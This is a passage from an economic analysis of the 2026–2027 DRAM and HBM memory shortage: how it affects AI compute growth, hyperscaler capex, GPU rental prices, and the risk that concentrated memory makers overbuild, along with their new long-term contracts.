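IDC's forecast for 2027 is close to this 25% scenario. The amount of memory freed could be smaller, since most of the lost phones are cheap ones with little memory, or larger, since phone makers are also putting less memory in the models they still sell. Either way, about three-quarters of the original consumer demand would remain. Even if the world then stopped making phones and PCs altogether, the freed wafers would give HBM output a one-time increase of only 60% to 80% over its 2026 level, while AI compute additions have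 been growing 2.5-fold a year.

The memory still used in phones will also be harder to divert to AI. IDC expects Android shipments to fall 15.8% in 2027 but iPhone shipments only 2.8%, because buyers of expensive phones are less sensitive to price. For the same reason, the decline in phone shipments does little to ease the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers, which are used to make chips for expensive models. Some of the freed memory will go to ordinary servers, which AI companies also need.

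Diverting memory from consumer devices therefore helps, but it frees little compared with the growth of AI. New supply matters more. TrendForce expected DRAM output in bits to grow 24% in 2027, over three times what a 25% cut in consumer devices would free. If all of that growth went to HBM, and each bit of HBM took the capacity of three bits of ordinary DRAM, HBM output would nearly double.

### Ways to use less memory

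AI companies can also get more computing from each gigabyte, for example by storing a model's weights as less precise numbers. A trillion weights take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits each, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. The chip also reads fewer bytes for each token, which saves bandwidth. But companies that use 4 bits have already made most of the possible saving. Going to 2 bits would save only another 250 GB, and models tend to make more mistakes at such low precision. Newer chips also do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a chip using it may still spend much of its time waiting for data from memory.

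Engineers can also shrink the key-value cache by letting several parts of the model share the same stored values, keeping a compressed version, or having some layers look only at recent text. The benefit depends on how much of the memory the cache fills. For DeepSeek R1 with 670 users at 32,000 tokens each, the weights take up 670 GB and the caches together take up another 670 GB. Compressing the caches sixfold, as TurboQuant reportedly did in tests, would cut the total from 1,340 GB to about 780 GB, or 42%. With only a few users, it would save almost nothing. If users' contexts grew to 200,000 tokens, the compressed caches would be about as large as the original ones.

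Another option is to use cheaper memory for data that the chip does not need immediately, such as the cache of a user who has paused. Chips that only process prompts can also use slower memory, because arithmetic usually limits that work. But this memory is too slow for generating text. It would take about 32 of the low-power DRAM modules described earlier to match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack.

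Ordinary DRAM, which is cheaper than HBM, is made from the same wafers. A Vera Rubin rack has the same amount of HBM as its predecessor but can have about three times as much ordinary DRAM. If a terabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a terabyte of ordinary DRAM, the wafer area per rack rises by nearly half. If the new rack's HBM4 takes four times as much, the increase is over 70%. Each new rack therefore adds considerably to the DRAM shortage.

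A more radical design keeps the whole model in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor die. This avoids HBM, but SRAM takes up a lot of space. Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor the size of an entire wafer, has 44 GB of SRAM, so a 500 GB model needs twelve wafers. Two B300s can hold the same model, and twelve wafers would provide the processor dies for well over a hundred B300s. The design can generate text very quickly, which may justify the cost for customers who will pay for fast answers. As a response to the memory shortage, it mainly replaces DRAM wafers with advanced processor wafers, which are also scarce.

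Chip designers are adding memory. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much HBM as Rubin, and that AMD's next accelerators will have 50% more than their predecessors. This makes sense if processor dies are scarce, because more memory lets each die do more useful work.

### Operations and useful capacity

A count in H100e measures only arithmetic, so it can miss much of the effect of a memory shortage. For generating text, memory bandwidth is often a better guide. Epoch AI puts the total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1-fold a year.

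Memory bandwidth has roughly kept up with arithmetic across all these chips, without clearly outgrowing it. Seventy million terabytes per second is the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s, and companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents of computing capacity by the end of 2025. Bandwidth growth looks faster than the 3.3-fold growth Epoch AI measured for computing capacity over a similar period, but the bandwidth figure is a running total that started near zero in 2022. Such a total can grow faster at first than the quarterly sales behind the 3.3-fold figure.

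Nvidia's B200 and B300 show how the choice of memory affects each measure. Each chip has eight HBM stacks and a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second, and counts as about 2.5 H100e. The B300 holds 288 GB, compared with the B200's 192 GB, because its stacks have twelve layers rather than eight. The table compares what Nvidia could make from 288 million GB of HBM.

| | B300 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
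| Chips | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Compute (H100e) | 2.5 million | 3.75 million |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 million | 12 million |
| Memory | 288 million GB | 288 million GB |

If HBM were the only scarce input, shorter stacks would give 50% more arithmetic and 50% more bandwidth. They would also need 50% more processor dies and packaging, which TSMC may not be able to supply. Total memory would stay the same, so the chips together could not hold more long conversations or agents' working records. A forecast in H100e would show 50% more compute, even for work that depends mostly on memory capacity.

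## Whether dearer memory means less compute or only a larger bill

Even when there is enough HBM to build accelerators, a high HBM price can leave buyers with less money for everything else, but it reduces compute only if buyers run out of money before suppliers run out of chips. Suppose suppliers can build 10 million accelerators in a year, each costs $50,000 installed, and buyers have $600 billion. Buyers could afford 12 million, but only 10 million are available, so they spend $500 billion. If more expensive memory raises the installed cost to $60,000, they still get 10 million but spend the full $600 billion. At $75,000, they can afford only 8 million.

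### Memory's share of cloud companies' spending

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory at 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while Deloitte puts it at 30% and 36%. The table applies both sets of shares to TrendForce's forecast that capex will grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, with 2025 capex set at 100.

| | Total capex | Memory | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
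| 2026, TrendForce's share | 198 | 93 | 105 |
| 2027, TrendForce's share | 297 | 202 | 95 |
| 2026, Deloitte's share | 198 | 59 | 139 |
| 2027, Deloitte's share | 297 | 107 | 190 |

Only TrendForce's figures for memory's share of capex imply that spending on everything else will fall in 2027, by 9%. A fall would probably mean much slower growth in compute, since better chips would have to make up for the lower spending. But whether spending falls depends on a few percentage points of memory's share. If capex grows 50% and memory starts at 47% of capex, spending on everything else shrinks only if memory's share rises above about 65%.

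Published estimates of memory's share are hard to compare because they measure different things. The semiconductor analyst Castellano reports that SemiAnalysis, the source of Deloitte's figures, has also estimated memory's share of the cost of Nvidia's AI systems.

| Estimate | Memory as a share of | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Accelerator component costs (HBM only) | 63% at the end of 2025 |
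| Deloitte | Component costs of high-end AI racks | About 25% |
| SemiAnalysis | Cost of Nvidia AI systems | Over 30% by the end of 2026, over 40% in 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis, used by Deloitte | Cloud companies' capex | 8% in 2023 and 2024, 30% in 2026 |
| TrendForce | Cloud companies' capex | 47% in 2026, 68% in 2027 |

Only the last two rows measure the same thing, and much of the gap between them comes from their dates. SemiAnalysis published its estimate in April 2026, when it expected DRAM prices to more than double that year and rise by another double-digit percentage in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). By late August, TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise to about 3.7 times their starting level over 2026, and HBM contract prices to rise 70% to 140% in 2027. Deloitte's article appeared in the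 summer but relies on the April estimate, so the shares it gives for memory are probably too low.

The two firms may also value memory differently. Nvidia pays memory makers well below the market rate, according to SemiAnalysis, so applying general contract prices to all the memory in AI servers will overestimate the makers' revenue. Nvidia then adds its own margin when it resells the memory. At a gross margin of 75%, $1 of memory adds $4 to the customer's bill. Neither TrendForce nor Deloitte specifies which price it uses.

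TrendForce's 68% is hard to reconcile with its other forecasts. In October it expected nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from an implied $465 billion in 2025, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news article. If the August percentages describe the same companies, their memory bill would be about $430 billion in 2026 and $940 billion in 2027. The same October update values AI servers in 2027 at nearly $920 billion, or 81% of all servers, which implies about $1.14 trillion for all servers. Memory for nine companies would then equal more than four-fifths of the value of all servers worldwide, leaving very little for Nvidia's processors. Some of the memory goes into separate storage systems, but hardly enough to explain this.

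World memory revenue gives a similar result. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that it would total $837 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027. TrendForce's November forecasts are much higher, at about $1,010 billion for 2026 and $1,572 billion for 2027. Even with TrendForce's figures, the nine companies' share of world memory spending would rise from 43% to 60% in one year. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow only 27% in 2027, slightly more than DRAM as a whole. The rest of the increase would therefore have to come mostly from the rise in HBM prices or from flash.

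If the nine companies instead kept their 43%, memory would make up about 49% of their capex in 2027. Spending on everything else would rise from 105 to about 151, or by more than 40%. This rough estimate suggests that memory will slow the growth of other spending in 2027 without reversing it.

### From the price of HBM to the price of an accelerator

Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component costs for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The later figure could be from 60% to 67% if only HBM's cost is uncertain, and from 54% to 73% if errors in every component's cost all push the share the same way. The estimate excludes server DRAM, storage and networking because it covers only the accelerator.

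If HBM is 63% of component costs and its price doubles, those costs rise by 63%. The effect on the selling price depends on how the chip designer responds. The example below starts with an accelerator that sells for $100 and has $25 of components, including $15.75 of HBM. It ignores all other production costs.

| What the designer does when HBM doubles in price | Component cost | Selling price | Gross margin |
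|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the increase | $40.75 | $100 | 59% |
| Adds the increase to the price | $40.75 | $115.75 | 65% |
| Keeps a 75% margin | $40.75 | $163 | 75% |

Actual spending in 2025 was close to the example. Epoch AI's estimates of chip purchases add up to about $196 billion, compared with $52 billion for components and $31.5 billion for HBM. HBM was therefore about 16% of what buyers paid for accelerators, so doubling its price would have added about 16% to their bill if designers had passed on only the extra cost. The data sets cover slightly different chips, since the purchases include some Chinese accelerators.

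Google and Amazon are more exposed than Nvidia to rising memory prices. They pay their manufacturing partners the cost of production plus a margin that is usually lower than Nvidia's. If components made up half the price of one of their chips, and HBM made up 63% of component costs, a doubling of the HBM price would add at least 31% to the chip's cost. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD is also more exposed than Nvidia because its accelerators carry more memory and it does not get Nvidia's favourable prices.

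Most of this increase had not happened by late 2026. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports TrendForce data in which server DDR5 prices rise in every quarter of 2026 while HBM4 prices stay flat from the second quarter on. Prices therefore rose far more in 2026 for the ordinary DRAM in a server than for the HBM on the accelerator. If HBM prices rise 70% to 140% in 2027, as TrendForce expects, the example chip would cost 11% to 22% more when the designer passes on only the extra cost, and 44% to 88% more when it keeps its percentage margin.

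Nvidia can also charge separately for the ordinary DRAM in its Vera Rubin racks, because it comes in removable SOCAMM modules. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (*AI Value Capture*, 2026) assume that Nvidia pays about $10 per gigabyte for these modules and think it could reasonably take a 60% margin, which would make the customer's price $25. At that price, the customer would pay $1.35 million for the maximum 54 terabytes in a rack, or nearly $19,000 per accelerator. The memory makers would receive $540,000 of the $1.35 million.

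### How forecasters can overestimate compute

Forecasters who start from spending multiply growth in capex by growth in compute per dollar. If they update their capex figures when companies raise budgets but keep the old growth rate for compute per dollar, they count the larger memory bill as extra compute. Dean's forecast has a related weakness because it assumes that the cost per H100e falls every year regardless of memory prices.

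In Epoch AI's purchase data, performance per dollar grew about 45% a year between 2023 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Combined with TrendForce's figure of 106% growth in capex, that rate implies that compute additions would triple in 2026 (2.06 × 1.45 ≈ 3.0). Epoch AI's October estimate of recent growth was 2.5-fold a year. From the 2025 base of 13 million H100e, the difference between tripling and 2.5-fold growth is about 6 million H100e in one year. Epoch AI's usual projection of roughly twofold growth was too low because it used the older capex trend of 70% a year, which left out the increase in budgets.

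A change in memory's share of spending gives a rough measure of the extra cost. If buyers purchase the same equipment and only the price of memory changes, the cost of the equipment is multiplied by

$$\frac{1 - m_0}{1 - m_1}$$

where m₀ is memory's share before the price change and m₁ its share afterwards. SemiAnalysis's increase from 8% in 2024 to 30% in 2026 gives 0.92 / 0.70, or about 1.31. The same equipment would cost 31% more, and a dollar would buy 24% less of it. At 45% a year, chips take about nine months to make up that loss. With TrendForce's 47% for 2026, the equipment would cost 74% more, and the delay would be about a year and a half.

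These are upper estimates for a given pair of shares, because part of the increase comes from machines with more memory, which is useful to buyers even if it doesn't raise the H100e count. The loss also happens only once. If memory costs stay high but stop rising faster than other costs, compute per dollar starts improving again at its usual rate.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives total spending of $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026. As a check, the table compares growth in this spending with Epoch AI's estimates of compute additions, assuming that additions grow at the recent 2.5-fold rate in 2026.

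| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capex | 1.73x | 1.87x |
| Growth in compute additions | 2.7x | 2.5x |
| Growth in compute per dollar of capex | 1.56x | 1.34x |

Compute per dollar was still improving in 2026, but more slowly. If it had improved at the 2025 rate, additions in 2026 would have been about 38 million H100e instead of 33 million. More expensive memory probably explains some of the 5 million difference, but it's hard to know how much because capex also pays for buildings, ordinary servers and equipment that will arrive later.

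New chip generations also make performance per dollar improve unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that it rose 23% for chips bought in 2024 and 91% for those bought in 2025, when Blackwell took over. Rubin only began to sell in volume late in 2026, so a smaller gain that year was likely even with cheap memory.

### What compute cost in 2026

Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025 and mostly assigns each chip a single price, so it cannot show what happened to hardware costs during the shortage. Rental price data is more recent and shows an increase. Nishball and colleagues report that one-year H100 contracts cost 40% more in spring 2026 than at their low in October 2025. List prices were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's rate for prepaid blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October, and that the smaller provider Runpod raised its rate from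 $3.29 to $3.99.

Memory does not explain all of this. An H100 from 2023 contains HBM that Nvidia paid for in 2023, so the shortage did not raise the cost of making it. Expensive memory can still raise its rental price by making new accelerators more expensive, but demand seems to matter more. The rental price of a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks of spring 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, but memory prices did not double in that time. Tunguz found that earlier jumps had coincided with the release of major AI models.

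The increases were also largest for the newest chips. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives median hourly prices by age of chip.

| Generation | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The median for the newest group rose partly because the group now includes better chips that were not on the market in October 2024. The modest rise for the 2020–2023 group is a better guide to the price of a fixed amount of compute, although its listings changed too.

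Renters were paying more for existing chips while the cost of new compute was still falling. Nishball and colleagues calculated in May that a data centre with Vera Rubin racks would cost $38.1 per watt, up from $37.4 for the previous generation, but would provide more than twice the performance per watt. A rental company could earn its usual return by charging $4.92 an hour for a Rubin accelerator. That is $0.28 an hour per petaflop (a thousand trillion operations per second), 60% less than the $0.70 renters were paying for the previous generation.

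Nishball and colleagues thought Nvidia could raise server prices by about 40% and still offer cheaper compute than the past trend would predict. Nvidia's pricing therefore affects the cost of compute at least as much as memory does. If Nvidia holds back, Rubin can offset most of the added memory cost. If it charges what customers are willing to pay, compute per dollar could stagnate even if memory becomes cheaper. The May calculation predates the HBM price rise that TrendForce expects in 2027. Even if that rise made each petaflop 20% more expensive to provide, the price would be about $0.34, less than half the earlier rate.

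### How far buyers can raise their budgets

People who expect compute to stay on trend despite higher memory prices can point out that buyers spent more. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 AI capex rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). TrendForce in May and 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓，2027年增幅预计达29%* (2026) in August reported that the companies had also raised their own guidance.

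| Capex guidance for 2026 | Before the spring increase | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion |
| Microsoft | – | $190 billion | $190 billion |

Some of the new money only covered higher prices. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion budget, or 13%, to higher prices for memory and other components. The budget was about 130% larger than the year before, and would still have been about 100% larger without the $25 billion. The 13% share fits SemiAnalysis's estimate of memory costs better than TrendForce's.

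TrendForce's forecast of the nine companies' capex growth in 2026 also rose, from 61% to 79% in May and 106% by October, so its final forecast of their spending was 28% higher than its first. That is close to the 31% extra cost calculated from SemiAnalysis's shares, although stronger demand also raised budgets. In October TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60%, mainly citing higher server prices, component shortages and suppliers' demands for payment in advance, so a forecaster should not treat that increase as extra compute.

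The companies cannot keep raising their budgets this way out of their own income. Operating cash flow at the five hyperscalers was growing about 23% a year, while capex was growing 70%. According to Epoch AI's projections in June, Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in, and Amazon was about to. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of that year, and Microsoft in 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capex, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

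So far the companies have found the money elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. All five were still profitable, because they deduct the cost of equipment from profit over several years.

AI labs have less money of their own, but they have also found lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the data centres and Google chips that Anthropic plans to use. Investors committed $34.5 billion of it for the chips, at interest rates of 5.75% on the largest portion and 8.5% on the riskiest. If memory had made those chips 20% more expensive, repaying the extra $6.9 billion over five years at 5.75% would cost about $1.6 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $47 billion by May.

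Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But in Anthropic's case, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the debt, and Google backed the rent on the data centres. Lenders were relying largely on suppliers that profit when Anthropic buys more. If AI revenue fell, those suppliers could lose sales and also have to pay out on their guarantees.

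Labs also have room to absorb higher prices. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% within months. At 70%, $100 of revenue requires $30 of compute. If compute became 31% more expensive, that $30 would rise to about $39, leaving a margin of about 61%. Higher prices are harder to absorb in research and training because they don't bring in revenue right away. Anthropic's total compute bill, including research and training, was close to $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

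TrendForce suggests that cloud companies could also save money by putting less DRAM in each server and asking for less HBM on each future AI chip. They could then buy as many accelerators as planned without a larger budget, but a count in H100e would not show the reduced memory capacity.

Higher prices are more likely to reduce compute from 2027 on, because analysts expect budgets to grow more slowly. Vanguard's consensus figures rise about 1.4-fold, from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027. At that pace, compute additions would grow 1.9-fold in 2027 if compute per dollar improves 1.34-fold again, or 2.2-fold if it improves at the faster rate of 2025. If capex instead grows 60%, as TrendForce forecasts, additions would grow 2.1-fold or 2.5-fold at those same two rates. Rubin could improve compute per dollar faster than either rate if Nvidia keeps its price down.

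The consensus spending forecast is nearly flat after 2027, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. The January consensus for 2026 was a third too low by July, so forecasts several years ahead deserve little confidence. But if budgets did stop growing, the amount of compute added each year could grow only as fast as the amount each dollar buys, and a further 31% rise in equipment costs would cancel most of a year's growth.

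## Whether three suppliers will overbuild again

Analysts expect cloud companies' capex to level off after 2027, and memory makers plan to open several large factories in 2028. If both happen on schedule, supply will grow quickly just as the biggest buyers stop raising their budgets. In the 1990s that would almost certainly have led to a glut. But three companies now make most of the world's DRAM, and they have more reason to hold back than the many makers that overbuilt then. They have also persuaded customers to sign contracts that typically last five years.

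### From about twenty makers to three

About 20 companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, and most left during or after a slump. Micron bought Texas Instruments' memory business in 1998. Hyundai took over LG's chip business a year later, creating the company now called SK Hynix. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM operations as Elpida, which later absorbed Mitsubishi's. Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, and Elpida, then the third-largest DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought Elpida in 2013 and still runs its Hiroshima factory, so the number of competitors fell but Elpida's main plant stayed open.

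The DRAM shares below come from TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq. The HBM figures are from IntuitionLabs' *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026) and are mostly older.

| | Share of DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | Aiming for about 38% by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | 28.7% | 62% of shipments in Q2 2025, 57% of revenue in Q3 2025 |
| Micron | 20.6% | Aimed for 23–24% by the end of 2025 |
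| All others | 12.9% | – |

The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Samsung's HBM revenue has since passed SK Hynix's, in the third quarter of 2026, as 권 and 박 report in the Korean news article *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026). Micron wants its HBM share to stay close to its DRAM share. If Micron has about 20% of the HBM market and Bernstein is right, Samsung now has more than 40%.

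### Why large makers might hold back

A large maker loses more than a small one when extra supply lowers the price, because the lower price applies to more existing sales. Suppose each extra 1% of world supply lowers the price by 5%. The table shows how a maker's revenue changes if it alone adds that 1%, ignoring production costs.

| Maker's share of supply | Revenue before | Revenue after | Change |
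|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 5.7 | +14% |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.45 | +4.5% |
| 20% | 20.0 | 19.95 | −0.3% |
| 38% | 38.0 | 37.05 | −2.5% |

In the 1990s, when a typical maker had about 5% of the market, expanding was profitable for that maker even if it hurt the industry as a whole. In this example, expanding is no longer profitable for Samsung, and Micron roughly breaks even. Large makers expand anyway, partly because a company that lets its rivals build may permanently lose customers to them, a risk the calculation leaves out.

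The 2023 glut is the best evidence that concentration makes a difference. Samsung kept expanding through the 2007 slump, whereas in 2023 Micron cut production and expected the whole industry's output to shrink. But the makers cut only after customers had stopped buying, and Micron's average price still fell by nearly half. Three suppliers may be better than ten at ending a glut, but the 2023 cuts don't show that they are better at preventing one.

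DRAM makers have also restrained competition illegally. Several of them conspired between 1998 and 2002 to fix the prices they charged large computer makers. Samsung paid a US fine of $300 million, Hynix $185 million and Infineon, Qimonda's former parent, $160 million. Micron escaped a fine by cooperating with investigators. In 2010 European regulators fined nine companies a total of more than €331 million.

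The conspiracy is weak evidence that makers can control the cycle. DRAM prices fell by at least half in 1998, and the industry's revenue fell by more than half in 2001, while the makers were colluding. They had agreed on prices but still built too much capacity. Three companies could coordinate more easily, and they can see one another's construction plans without talking.

A later US lawsuit accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of jointly limiting supply in 2016 and 2017, when the price of DRAM nearly tripled. The courts dismissed it because the buyers had not offered enough plausible evidence of an agreement. Another buyer sued the three companies on similar grounds in June 2026. Each maker may legally limit supply for its own reasons, but it can't ask the others to promise the same, so it always risks being the only one limiting supply.

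### When one supplier has a bad year

Concentration also means that a problem at one company removes a larger share of supply. If Samsung lost a tenth of a year's output, the world would lose nearly 4% of its DRAM, taking revenue share as a rough guide to output. Goldman Sachs puts the 2026 shortfall at 4.1%, so that loss would almost double it.

In September 2013 a fire stopped production at SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi, China, which made about half the company's DRAM. Spot prices jumped within days, and the factory took months to recover fully. Most shocks are smaller. After an earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, Micron estimated that it would lose at most a mid-single-digit percentage of one quarter's DRAM supply. A long strike or a trade restriction in South Korea could do far more damage, because Samsung and SK Hynix together earn two-thirds of the world's DRAM revenue and do most of their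 manufacturing in that country.

HBM supply can also fall short when a maker's factories are working but its chips fail its main customer's tests. Samsung spent more than a year trying to get its HBM3E through Nvidia's tests, which helps explain why SK Hynix had 62% of HBM shipments in mid-2025. Samsung's HBM4 passed, and the company began shipping it in early 2026. A maker whose HBM fails can use its wafers for ordinary DRAM instead, so a failure can make HBM scarcer and ordinary DRAM cheaper.

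### What the makers are spending

The makers looked cautious late in 2025. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* (2026) cites TrendForce's November 2025 estimates of 2026 capex, about $20 billion for Samsung, $20.5 billion for SK Hynix and $13.5 billion for Micron. These figures appear to cover only DRAM. Most of the money was for HBM equipment and better processes, and TrendForce expected bit supply to grow only by a mid-teens percentage.

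Micron has since raised its plans repeatedly. The table shows figures for its fiscal years, which end around the start of September. They come from *Earnings call transcript*, an Investing.com report, Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026), Lichtenberg's *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (2026) and 鲍's *美光电话会* (2026), a Chinese news article.

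| Date | Capex for fiscal 2026 | Capex for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $18 billion | – |
| March 2026 | Over $25 billion | Over $35 billion |
| June 2026 | About $27 billion | About $45 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $27 billion (spent) | Over $50 billion |

The last figure for 2027 follows from Micron's guidance of about $25 billion for the first half of the year and more for the second. 李 reports in *美光：2027年近半资本开支盖厂房，位元供给增速仍只有20%出头* (2026), a Chinese news article, that by December analysts expected about $55 billion. At that level, Micron alone would spend as much in 2027 as TrendForce had expected all three makers to spend on DRAM in 2026, although Micron's total includes flash.

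SK Hynix has said only that its capex will be significantly higher in 2027 than in 2026. In August 2026 its board approved 54.3 trillion won (about $38 billion) for two factories, one for DRAM and HBM and one for flash. The company's operating profit in the third quarter alone was 83.3 trillion won (SK Hynix, 2026), so lack of money will not limit its expansion.

Micron is no longer restraining its capital spending in dollar terms, though that spending has fallen as a share of revenue. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, it spent $19.6 billion on property and equipment, or 25% of its revenue, compared with 39% a year earlier. Revenue rose mainly because memory became more expensive, and a factory produces the same number of bits whatever they sell for, so dollar spending is a better guide to future supply.

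The remaining caution is about equipment. Micron's management said that buildings would take nearly half of its capex in fiscal 2027, up from about a third in 2026. If the total is $55 billion, spending on buildings will roughly triple, from $9 billion to about $26 billion, while other spending, mostly on equipment, will grow by about 60%, from $18 billion to $29 billion. Micron plans to install the equipment in stages as customers need it. SK Hynix is also bringing construction forward, and says it will open cleanrooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) in stages and install equipment according to demand.

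This plan could make the cycle milder. The long delay between ordering a factory and using it causes the swings in the cobweb model, and a finished building shortens that delay. A maker that sees demand weaken can also leave half the building empty. But Micron aims to keep its share of the industry's bits stable. If the other makers think the same way, one maker's decision to fill its building will push the others to fill theirs.

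### New factories and the year of a possible glut

The dates below, which cover DRAM and HBM, come from IntuitionLabs, Borecraft, 권 and 박, Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) and Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, a transcript of Micron's June call.

| Factory | Maker | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | SK Hynix | Full capacity at the end of 2026 |
| Yongin 1, South Korea | SK Hynix | First cleanroom in February 2027 |
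| Idaho 1, US | Micron | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan (bought as an existing factory) | Micron | Significant shipments in mid-2027 |
| P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung | 2028 |
| Hiroshima expansion, Japan | Micron | Second half of 2028 |
| Idaho 2, US | Micron | Late 2028 |
| Indiana, US (HBM) | SK Hynix | Cleanroom by October 2028, volume production in 2029 |
| Yongin 2, South Korea | SK Hynix | First cleanroom in June 2029 |
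| New York 1, US | Micron | 2030 |

李 gives mid-2028 as the start date for both Hiroshima and Idaho 2. A factory that starts in 2028 will add most of its output in 2029 or later, because a new production line takes time to reach full volume.

Supply looks unlikely to exceed demand in 2027. TrendForce expected DRAM bit supply to grow 24% that year, and SK Hynix expects demand to grow by a mid-20s percentage, as 董 reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). If both are right, the gap between supply and demand will stay about the same. Micron expects the industry's shipments to grow by a low-20s percentage in both 2027 and 2028.

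In the next table, supply starts 5.1% below demand in 2027, as Goldman Sachs estimates, and then grows 22% a year. That growth rate is close to Micron's outlook for 2028, but it is only an assumption for 2029.

| Yearly growth in demand after 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 6.6% short | 8.1% short |
| 17% (Goldman's forecast for 2028) | 1.0% short | 3.2% surplus |
| 10% | 5.3% surplus | 16.7% surplus |

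On these numbers, 2029 is the first year in which supply exceeds demand without a large disappointment. It could happen in 2028, because demand growth of 15.8% instead of Goldman's 17% would close the gap. If the factories opening in 2028 fill up quickly and supply grows 30% in 2029, the surplus in the middle row becomes 10%. Prices could fall before a surplus appears, as TrendForce expects, because buyers bid less aggressively once they see new supply coming.

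The makers disagree that they are overbuilding. SK Hynix's management said that more investment and factories do not mean more supply, because HBM uses so many wafers and process upgrades yield fewer extra bits. That argument explains why doubling capex has not doubled bit growth. It is less convincing for 2029, because much of Micron's added spending is on buildings that have not yet produced anything.

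### How the new contracts work

A long-term agreement commits a maker to supply a set amount of memory and a customer to buy it. Earlier agreements usually fixed the quantity and left the price to quarterly negotiation, which gave makers little protection in a slump. In the 2023 glut, even a customer that bought everything it had promised would have paid much less for it.

The 2026 contracts also cover price. Micron's usually run from 2026 to the end of 2030 and are take-or-pay, so the customer has to pay for the agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. Most of the large ones set a price floor and a ceiling equal to the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The price resets each quarter within those limits, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. A few contracts have a fixed price or no price limits.

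Micron has not published the price floor, but says it would give a gross margin well above its best in any earlier cycle, which was in the low 60s in percentage terms. Micron's gross margin was 85% in the quarter to May, so memory it sold for $100 cost about $15 to make. To earn a 62% margin at the same cost, it would have to charge about $40. One analyst on the June call estimated a floor of about $700 for a server module that then sold for $1,500. The floor is therefore probably around 40% to 50% of the mid-2026 price.

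Customers also put down deposits. By October they had committed $32 billion under 26 agreements, most of it in cash. Micron holds the money and returns it mainly in the second half of the term if the customer keeps buying. The deposits are not payments for memory, and a customer that abandons its agreement loses them.

The deposits are large enough to matter but much smaller than what customers owe. 鲍 reports that the 26 agreements guarantee Micron about $150 billion at minimum prices and quantities, and the deposits cover about 21% of that. If Micron could collect nothing beyond the deposit, a customer would save money by leaving if the market price fell more than 21% below the floor, which is about 60% to 70% below the mid-2026 price. DRAM fell further than that in 1996 and in 2008. In practice, leaving would cost more because Micron could sue for the rest. But a maker that hopes to keep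 selling to Microsoft or Google may prefer to renegotiate, and these contracts have not yet been through a slump.

The guaranteed amount is also small compared with Micron's revenue in the boom. Spread over a little more than four years, $150 billion is about $35 billion a year, a seventh of the annualized revenue Micron forecast for the quarter to November. That $35 billion is more than twice Micron's revenue in fiscal 2023, so the company would be much safer in a bust than it was then. But it is well below the $55 billion that analysts expect Micron to invest in fiscal 2027, so Micron could still have good reason to cancel factories.

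### How much of the market the contracts cover

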